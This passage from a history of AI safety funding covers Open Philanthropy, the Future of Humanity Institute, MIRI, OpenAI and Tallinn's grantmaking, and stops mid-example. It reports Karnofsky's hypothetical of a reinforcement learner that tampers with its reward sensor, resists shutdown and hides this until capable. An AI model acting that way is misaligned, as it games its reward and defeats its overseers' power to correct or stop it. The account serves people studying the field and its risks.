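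Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the grants. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements because it had not examined the projects in depth.

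Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some academics were describing their existing research as AI safety. A researcher who studies software verification, for instance, can truthfully claim that verified software is safer, then use the grant to continue the same work. A grant therefore didn't necessarily add a researcher to the field, though it may have led the recipient to think about new problems.

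The grants were also small. Many projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. This was partly because the organisers, on the reviewers' advice, had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. The call for proposals had given about $100,000 as the minimum for a project, but ten of the 32 project grants in the annual report were below that. The competition also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15%. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities.

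Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the application required too much work for so little money. Those applicants stayed, but some strong candidates from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds of review. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but suspected that the small budgets were one reason. It also suspected that the withdrawals might explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the approach behind most recent progress in AI. If so, spreading the money over more projects may have driven away some of the researchers the competition most needed.

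Open Philanthropy's grant mattered most for the lowest-ranked projects. About eight of the 37 had ranked too low to be funded before it offered the money. After a year, six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants.

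By April 2017 the winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's count. These totals may include work they would have done without the funding.

There was some evidence that the competition influenced government funders. Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in a call for proposals on AI. But an official there had contacted him partly because of the open letter, so the change might have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the competition had encouraged a US military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence for this.

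### Leverhulme, the European Research Council and Open Philanthropy

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, gave £10m for a new centre on the future of intelligence. At the exchange rate of the time, this was about twice what Musk and Open Philanthropy had just given the 37 winners in total. The centre would be at Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). It would study the opportunities and challenges that AI creates for humanity, a much wider subject than alignment. Some of the money reached the Future of Humanity Institute, whose funders in 2017 included the Trust.

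The institute also won €2m from the European Research Council, which distributes EU money for academic research. The grant funded work on how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty, and on whether some rule could improve on the precautionary principle. Under that principle, society should avoid actions that might cause serious harm, even when the evidence of that harm is weak. The work is relevant to AI policy, but it is not research on how to align an AI system.

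These awards brought the institute respectability and public money, but little flexibility. By early 2017 it was receiving and spending around £1m a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that arrived irregularly. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) recommended a grant of £1,620,452 (just under $2m), mainly to address this. The institute planned to add £1m to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327m, so that it could hire without waiting for grant decisions and keep paying researchers between grants. The rest was for new junior staff.

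Open Philanthropy had some doubts about the institute. Bostrom had produced much of its best work, and his position was already funded, so more money might not yield proportionally more research. Junior researchers received little supervision. The staff also had limited technical skill in machine learning, though recent hires had begun to address that. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. He knew the institute well, having co-written one of its reports in 2014.

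In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered the institute far more, in a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called this the largest donation in the history of the philosophy faculty, to which the institute belonged. As well as technical AI safety, the money paid for work on AI governance, biosecurity and long-term strategy, scholarships for up to eight graduate students, and a two-year programme for young researchers. Open Philanthropy separately gave Oxford £323,646 for research that Allan Dafoe led at the institute on the global politics of AI.

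With this money, the institute grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. It also trained people who made their main contributions elsewhere. Jan Leike, for example, spent time there before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Why much of the largest grant went unspent

Open Philanthropy committed £6m of its £13.4m grant to the institute at the start and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, it had committed $12,250,810 when it last changed the figure in January 2021, with the remainder conditional on successful hiring.

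The gap between the maximum and the commitment is larger than it looks, because the maximum is in pounds and the commitment is in dollars. At the exchange rates of those years, $12.25m was worth roughly £9m to £10m. That left between £3m and £4.5m of the maximum uncommitted, and some of the committed money may also have gone unspent. Sandberg says only that a "large part" of the grant went unspent.

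Even when the institute had the money to hire someone, the philosophy faculty had to process the appointment, because the institute's staff were employees of the university. Sandberg says that the faculty had too few administrators to do this quickly. Starting in 2020, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. When the institute could not fill a post, it lost the researcher and, under the terms of the grant, the money reserved for that post.

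Even small grants took a lot of work. By the institute's staff's count, it took 308 emails to get one such grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered to fund an expanded project to forecast the spread of Covid-19. The project would have employed outside software engineers, and the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept.

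The freeze had exceptions. Ough reports that the institute sometimes negotiated exemptions from the hiring ban. In 2021 Open Philanthropy also recommended $3.1m, through the university, for the institute's programmes for young researchers, and sent another $400,000 for administration through a charity outside Oxford. The decline continued, however, and by June 2022 the institute had only as many staff as in 2017.

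### Two accounts of the freeze

Nearly everything public about the freeze comes from the institute's side. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence and acknowledges that his history is not unbiased. Ough interviewed former staff, all of whom believed that the faculty had designed the restrictions to hinder their work. Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor.

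Oxford itself has given little explanation. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. The university answered detailed questions with the general statement it had issued when the institute closed. That statement refers to regular reviews of "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and recognises the institute's contribution, but does not mention the freeze.

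Some of the evidence for the faculty's case came from people who had worked at the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of its offences were trivial, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email system or leaving the faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card. Cotton-Barratt made a more serious complaint when he resigned in August 2021, writing that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Sandberg also concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and communicated poorly with the rest of Oxford.

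Open Philanthropy's money may have worsened the institute's relations with the university. The institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Unrestricted funding also reduced its need to publish in leading journals, which was how the faculty judged success. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which staff said was badly received. A donor can press a charity to change its management, but the university controlled the institute's appointments.

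The Global Priorities Institute, a similar body in the same faculty, outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute, which suggests that rules alone do not explain what happened. Ough also describes the Global Priorities Institute's work as easier for other academics to recognise. Both points support the view that the Future of Humanity Institute's conduct and subject matter contributed to its difficulties. Without Oxford's own account of its reasons, outsiders cannot judge whether the faculty's response was fair.

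### The closure

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had sent to an online discussion group in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or run the institute. In August the university concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Senior staff had meanwhile considered moving the institute to another department or a college, or leaving Oxford, but none of the plans succeeded.

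Late that year, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

The institute's largest team, Dafoe's AI governance group, had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It continued as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

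## Why did Open Philanthropy enter the field, and what did it fund?

Open Philanthropy's leaders were slow to start funding work on AI risk. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the organization, advised donors to withhold money from the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30m to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Its money also let the Oxford institute grow to about 40 people.

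### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. It looked for charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and ready to expand, and research on a future technology could hardly meet those criteria. In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project that would consider any kind of giving. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started Good Ventures the same year, and the partnership between their foundation and GiveWell grew into the Open Philanthropy Project.

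Open Philanthropy (2017) described its main task as helping Tuna and Moskovitz give away their fortune. It had spent the years since 2012 mostly choosing causes, and first gave on a large scale in 2016. That year the couple gave over $100m on its recommendation across all causes, excluding their gifts to GiveWell's recommended charities.

Open Philanthropy judged causes by how much was at stake (importance), how few others were working on them (neglectedness), and whether more work could make a real difference (tractability). Between 2013 and 2015 its staff used these criteria to select areas as different as farm animal welfare, immigration policy and pandemic preparedness. AI risk did well on importance from the start, but Karnofsky doubted for years that anyone could do useful work on it.

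### The 2012 case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky first met supporters of the Singularity Institute in 2007. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Readers kept asking about the institute, so in May 2012 he explained his reasons at length on Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong. He stressed that the arguments were his own, although GiveWell's other staff agreed with the conclusion.

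He began by summarising the institute's reasoning. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an AI vastly more intelligent than people. It would probably have a "utility function", a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is. It would probably also have enough power to reshape the world to get the highest score. Most possible formulas leave out things that people value, so the AI would in effect wipe out humanity unless its designers made the formula "Friendly". Researchers therefore need a theory of Friendliness before the first such machine exists.

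Karnofsky doubted that a theory of this kind would protect anyone. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute had built its AI and shown 100 of the world's best-qualified people an apparently airtight argument that the AI was Friendly. The argument might contain a mistake or use a faulty definition of safety, as often happens with security proofs in cryptography. Or the AI might have an inaccurate picture of the world. On the institute's own assumptions, a small error could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory before everything depended on it.

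He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the agent carries out the action, while the tool presents its calculation and leaves the decision to the user. Nearly all software could already run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work that way too. A powerful tool might also help people work out how to build a safe agent. He argued that by concentrating on agents, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design.

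Finally, Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of Friendliness would prove irrelevant. Specialised AI systems, he argued, might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any earlier theory would be useless. He had made the same point to Jaan Tallinn the year before, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped for inventions such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved in ways its makers didn't expect. Karnofsky said that some of the institute's work "seems a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

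Overall, he judged that the institute would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make human extinction more likely.

Karnofsky also had a low opinion of the institute as an organisation. Its supporters pointed to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but he could find no public statement by either man endorsing its specific arguments. The institute had set itself few goals that an outsider could check. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had few achievements to support this, and they spent much of their time on forum posts and rationality training instead of research. In February 2011, according to Karnofsky's (2011) notes from an interview with the staff, the institute's president was planning an expert panel to make sense of research on topics such as diet. The 2009 theft added to Karnofsky's doubts about how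 well the institute was run.

Many supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He considered this a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a huge but very improbable payoff to justify almost any demand. He pointed out that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the two people most closely associated with the institute, also rejected the argument.

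Even so, Karnofsky thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause. He suggested that donors who cared about it put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later, and wait for better organisations. Tuna, Dario Amodei and Nick Beckstead were among those who commented on his draft. Tuna later funded AI safety on a large scale, and Amodei and Beckstead later helped Open Philanthropy decide which groups to support.

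### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied in a comment on Karnofsky's criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He accepted that many of the objections were correct, especially those about past competence. He thought others were mistaken but admitted that the institute had never answered them clearly in writing, and he said it was already making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky considered this frankness a significant point in the institute's favour.

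Muehlhauser followed with a longer *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, and Yudkowsky wrote a separate answer about tools and agents. They argued that tool AI would also be dangerous. They also said that comparing tools with other designs was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job, and that people were wrong to think the institute had committed to building one particular kind of agent. Muehlhauser cited Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, his Harry Potter story and the Singularity Summit as achievements of the institute. Karnofsky answered that the institute needed stronger evidence of success if it wanted donors to judge it by this broader mission.

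The replies were strongest on design, since a theory of safe AI would have to cover tools as well as agents. They were weaker on the lack of achievements and endorsements, which was Karnofsky's main reason for caution.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of view in a long personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, and a shorter post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). The question that mattered most to him was why so few people with relevant expertise worried about AI's goals. In 2012 he assumed that experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them.

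After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Many of their colleagues had no interest in the subject or feared that discussing it would make them look unserious, but they seemed to have no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In January 2014 his team began what it called a "shallow investigation". By June he suspected that experts were neglecting useful work without having carefully judged it unnecessary.

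The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later that year affected Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before publication and found its message similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or mock it. Instead, Stuart Russell publicly agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 then convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

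His technical views also shifted. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made effective agents seem easier to build than effective tools. His idea of a safe tool also depended on people being able to see how it had reached its conclusions, and deep learning systems were hard to understand. He still thought tools might work, but he had become less confident.

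Karnofsky therefore stopped treating experts' silence as evidence against the risk, and no longer relied on tool AI to remove the danger. He had also thought that projects would rarely achieve much without "feedback loops", meaning chances to try something, see how it goes and adjust. He became less strict about this after reading the history of philanthropy and science, which persuaded him that people had sometimes succeeded mainly by careful reasoning.

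He still rejected donations justified by an infinitesimal chance of success, but had learned that leading people at MIRI and the Oxford institute did not rely on that argument. They thought they could defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios that worried them. He still preferred projects with good feedback, and warned against backing an idea just because it was logical and had no obvious flaws. Neither piece revisits his 2012 estimate that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably end in disaster.

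Part of Karnofsky's new evidence came from a small social circle. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had moved from the Oxford institute to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky was also coming to think more highly of the effective altruism community. He considered his changing social life a minor influence. Russell's agreement and the weakness of the published criticisms are better evidence because readers can check them, but much of Karnofsky's account depends on private conversations and second-hand reports.

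### The case for giving in 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky argued for making AI risk a priority. His companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and he was much more confident that it was at least 1%.

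Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be mostly good, but he thought two dangers were large enough to make the cause unusually important. People might misuse a very powerful technology, for instance to impose authoritarian rule, and developers might lose control of a system by accident. His example of an accident was a reinforcement learner that discovers it can tamper with the sensor reporting its reward. The system could then set the sensor to the maximum and try to prevent anyone from shutting it down. It might not do this until it was very capable, so it could pass every earlier test. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall, but he thought the stakes justified work on preventing one.

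Karnofsky also considered the cause neglected. Few researchers in the large field of machine learning worked on these dangers, and the small groups that did had little contact with mainstream research. Elon Musk, the main donor to the 2015 competition, was by then devoting his attention and much of his money to OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor of similar size who was focusing on the problem.

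Tractability remained Holden Karnofsky's biggest reservation. In 2012 he had argued that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early safety research would prove irrelevant. By 2016 he had reversed much of this view and saw useful problems to work on, such as getting a system to learn people's values or to notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation. He also thought that long-term support from donors could build up a community of researchers who would be useful later, even if their first projects failed.

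To test these views, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. It had spoken to 25 when Karnofsky wrote his essay. About three quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most seemed to support the general aims, though few had thought about the subject for long. A few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made the field look more sympathetic than it was.

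Karnofsky listed several ways the decision might be wrong. Open Philanthropy's advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber". Publicity about the risks might lead governments to regulate AI too early, or turn researchers against safety work. Companies might solve the problem without a foundation's help. He still wanted to go ahead, partly because he thought a philanthropist with this much money should be willing to make large bets.

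At first, Open Philanthropy mostly committed staff time to AI safety. It had more money than it could spend well, and few AI safety projects were ready to receive grants. Karnofsky planned to put more senior staff time into AI that year than into any other cause, though not necessarily more money.

### The first grants to universities

Open Philanthropy entered the field by contributing nearly $1.2m to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. A panel of experts chose the winners, and Karnofsky later explained that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose them. After Musk's gift, he had wondered whether the cause was still neglected. The competition and a survey of the field that he commissioned from Daniel Dewey helped persuade him that it was.

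In 2016 Open Philanthropy helped Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with a grant reportedly worth about $5.5m, roughly 16 times what he had won in the 2015 competition. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the grant was meant to help establish AI alignment research.

Open Philanthropy wanted leading AI researchers to take charge of safety work, and Russell was an obvious choice. He had written a standard textbook on AI, so his colleagues could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $11m more, to be spent over five years.

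Dewey, who became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, described helping the field grow as a way to judge the programme's progress. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey acknowledged that growth might not be the right strategy, but said it at least gave the staff something to measure. Counting researchers is easier than telling whether they have made AI safer. But as the 2015 competition had shown, some of the people counted may have relabelled existing research.

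### Reviewing MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy put far more work into its 2016 grant to MIRI. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from MIRI's mathematical work on agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

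Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided the four written results among themselves. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. The staff and advisers then met for a full day to compare their impressions.

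Most reviewers found the work technically difficult but unimpressive, with one paper as a clear exception. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its staff. That weakens the review as evidence against MIRI. It also meant that MIRI would struggle to get a favourable verdict from anyone outside its circle, a serious problem for a group asking for donations. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about the research.

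Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5m a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided on $500,000 for one year. Its staff thought they could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5m a year, and chose a figure that would show they saw value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. They expected to offer similar sums to some of the stronger academic researchers in the field.

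Much of the argument for the grant concerned things other than the papers. The advisers agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having written in depth about AI's goals as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was doing so. Its staff might produce better work in a new programme on machine learning, and their pessimism about standard methods added variety to the field. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI for its staff's time on the review.

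However, the staff worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety. They planned to reassess the grant thoroughly after two years and warned that they would probably stop renewing it within three if the case for the research did not improve.

Open Philanthropy's harsh review of MIRI in 2016 did little to limit its support in the long run. The $3.75m it awarded MIRI in 2017 came to $1.25m a year, not far below the sum it had rejected in 2016. The $7.7m it awarded in 2020 came to $3.85m a year, more than two and a half times the rejected sum.

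### The $30m grant to OpenAI

In September 2016, Open Philanthropy stopped explaining most of its grants in depth, although it planned to continue doing so for some (*Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*). In March 2017, it explained its grant to OpenAI in detail because the grant was so large and had such an unusual structure.

OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy proposed a bigger deal, in which it would give OpenAI $10m a year for three years to spend as it chose and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

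Open Philanthropy cared more about this partnership than about what the money would buy. It wanted to work closely with a group that was trying to build transformative AI and could hire top researchers, because it expected such groups to strongly influence how safely the technology developed. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. The partnership could also teach Open Philanthropy about the field and make safety research a more respectable career.

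The grant to OpenAI was 60 times the size of the 2016 grant to MIRI, and Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the amount. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It thought long-range plans for AI were likely to fail, so a close relationship with a leading developer might be more useful than any single line of research. OpenAI also had other large donors, so it would not depend on Open Philanthropy as some smaller groups did.

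Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had disagreed in the past. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might help but could also be dangerous if major discoveries needed to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, though it expected more in the future.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

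These ties mattered because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI as a leading laboratory, and two of them worked there. Open Philanthropy disclosed the conflict, but readers could not tell from the disclosure how much it had affected the advice. Open Philanthropy had also consulted other laboratories and safety groups, and the prediction that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important was right. It is less clear that a board seat was a good way to make the company safer.

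Soon after the announcement, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman questioned the exchange in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI did not need the money much and was mainly getting a respected funder's endorsement of its claim to be working on safety. He thought the two organisations were validating each other.

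Other critics later argued that OpenAI had made the world more dangerous by speeding up AI development, which would make both the money and the endorsement harmful. In an interview, Karnofsky acknowledged that some people held this view, and he defended the board seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage.

The forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* includes a fuller defence. One commenter said it was normal for major early backers to get board seats, and recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, had offered this one as a friendly invitation, not as part of a hard bargain. If so, OpenAI may not have given up much, which would weaken Hoffman's suspicion that it wanted something other than money in return. But this does not answer his complaint that the grant made OpenAI look safer. The discussion also includes the argument that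 a director's influence is hard to prove, and that legal restrictions may prevent people from describing it.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership by whether it had changed OpenAI's actions or Open Philanthropy's own beliefs. The public defence gives reasons why evidence of a change in OpenAI's actions is hard to produce, but no example of a specific decision there that Karnofsky changed. Outsiders therefore have little basis for crediting the grant with making the company safer.

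The $30m grant also distorts totals for alignment research. It was general support for an organisation that, by Open Philanthropy's own description, spent most of its effort on advancing AI. Counting it as AI safety funding reflects Open Philanthropy's purpose, but only an unknown share paid for alignment.

### From a few grants to hundreds

Open Philanthropy went on to fund research groups, policy institutes and training programmes. An outside count of its grants database, last updated in January 2025, found about $336m for AI safety, or 12% of the $2.8bn it had given to all causes. The median AI safety grant was about $257,000 but the average was $1.67m, so a few very large grants accounted for much of the money.

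By the same count, Open Philanthropy awarded about $46m in AI safety grants in 2023 and was probably still the largest funder in the field. Some of that year's grants were for work quite far from alignment research.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | General support for research on trends in AI | $6.9m |
| Center for AI Safety | General support | $4.0m |
| EleutherAI | Research on how AI models work internally | $2.6m |
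| FAR AI | General support for a safety research group | $0.46m |
| Conjecture | A training programme for alignment researchers | $0.25m |

EleutherAI's grant is the only one in this table that was specifically for alignment research. The yearly totals include the full amount of each grant in the year it was awarded, so a few large grants can make them jump.

Staff time had limited the programme since 2016. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's research for a decision on a $500,000 grant, and Open Philanthropy could not examine hundreds of grants that closely without hiring many more people. By mid-2026 it had about 70 people working on AI safety. Karnofsky had left in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving.

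Open Philanthropy usually finds projects to fund through its own research instead of waiting for applications, but in 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and reportedly planned to spend about $40m on them. The planned amount was more than five times what the 2015 competition had awarded.

In the same year, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It still gets most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz but is trying to work with more donors.

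The outside estimate of about $400m for 2025 is the sum of 226 public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Both funds cover much more than alignment: the first can include policy and security, and the second can include pandemics. The $46m figure for 2023 comes from a different selection of grants, so the difference between the two figures reflects both real growth and a change in what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving spent far more on the broad field in 2025 than Open Philanthropy had in its early years, but neither total measures spending on alignment research alone.

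## How do the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other private funders choose grants?

Open Philanthropy's staff investigated grants themselves, so their time limited how many they could examine closely. Jaan Tallinn, for years the second-largest private donor in the field, instead asks a changing panel of outsiders to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at every organisation that applies. Software then calculates the grants from their estimates. Other private funders leave the choice to a few managers, to advisers, or to individuals with their own budgets.

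### Tallinn's money

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who became rich as a co-founder of Skype. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced Tallinn's concern about AI to his early investment in the London company DeepMind. His concern seems to have begun earlier, since he was already matching donations to the Singularity Institute in December 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. Longterm Wiki credits Yudkowsky's influence in 2009, but it is a machine-written reference site and therefore a weak source.

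Tallinn later co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and gave money to MIRI and the Oxford institute. He also kept investing in AI companies. Kahn describes him as an early backer of OpenAI, and according to Longterm Wiki he led a $124m investment round in Anthropic. He may therefore profit from companies that some of his grantees want to restrain.

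He told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. Giving the coins away directly avoids the capital gains tax he would owe if he sold them first, which leaves more for the recipient. In 2018 and 2020 he gave ether and bitcoin worth about $750,000 at the time to Faculty, a London AI company in which he had invested. The gifts paid for research on making present-day AI systems fairer and easier to understand.

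In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn made a public commitment to give money from 2020 to 2024. For at least two of those years, he set the minimum at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The minimum rose from $14.4m in 2021 to $42m in 2024 because ether's lowest price almost tripled.

Tallinn exceeded it both times. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reported $22m of "endpoint grants", meaning grants to the organisations that finally spend the money. He noted that $1.9m of this had gone to regranting organisations and perhaps did not belong in the total. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51m, plus $2m for administration and grantmaking software.

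### From BERI to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, co-founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017. BERI supports university research groups from outside their universities, so it can often hire people or buy equipment faster than the universities can. Tallinn also gave BERI money to pass on to other organisations. In 2019 Critch set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, and BERI provided about $2m of that money to start it.

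The fund is "virtual", meaning that its staff collect applications and organise their evaluation, while donors pay for most of the grants. Tallinn has always been the main donor. Jed McCaleb, who had given MIRI cryptocurrency in 2014, contributed about $1m over four rounds in 2020 and 2021.

In the first half of 2021, while Oxford's philosophy faculty was restricting the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $478,000 for BERI's collaboration with the institute. The money went to BERI, so it did not have to pass through the university.

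### The S-process, step by step

Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, developed the fund's procedure, called the S-process. The "S" stands for "simulation", according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Details have changed from round to round, but the main steps have stayed the same.

An organisation first applies for a speculation grant, a quick payment that one volunteer can approve. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, about 20 volunteers were chosen in 2022 and shared a budget of about $4m. Each volunteer's budget grows or shrinks depending on how highly the organisations they backed are rated in the later, slower process. The volunteers have varied interests, and their grants include $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society.

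These volunteers now have substantial power over who is considered. Applicants need a speculation grant to be sure of a full review, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

Tallinn then chooses the "recommenders", usually six, who evaluate the applications. In late 2021 he looked for varied views and a mix of new and experienced people, and made part of the selection at random. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest. They may answer questions about an organisation with which they have a conflict, but cannot direct money to it.

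Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, called a marginal utility function, which shows the value of the next dollar given how much the organisation has already received. In late 2021 recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between those points. They also drew a curve for keeping money until a later round.

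The recommenders meet several times to discuss the applicants. The software picks out the largest disagreements so the group can focus on them. The recommenders can revise their curves until a deadline.

Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he values each additional dollar a given recommender directs. These curves determine each recommender's share of the budget. In late 2021, the recommender with the largest share directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest.

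Finally, the software simulates the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, it moves $1,000 from one recommender's share to the applicant for which that person's curve is currently highest. Each grant moves the applicant further along every recommender's curve, which usually makes it less attractive to all of them. The turns continue until the shares are used up. Tallinn can then adjust the results and make grants that the process did not endorse.

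### An example with $300,000

Suppose a funder divides $300,000 equally between two recommenders, Anna and Ben. Three organisations apply: Alder, Birch and Cedar. Anna and Ben each score the value of the first dollar given to each organisation. Every score falls by one point for each $25,000 the organisation receives, until it reaches zero.
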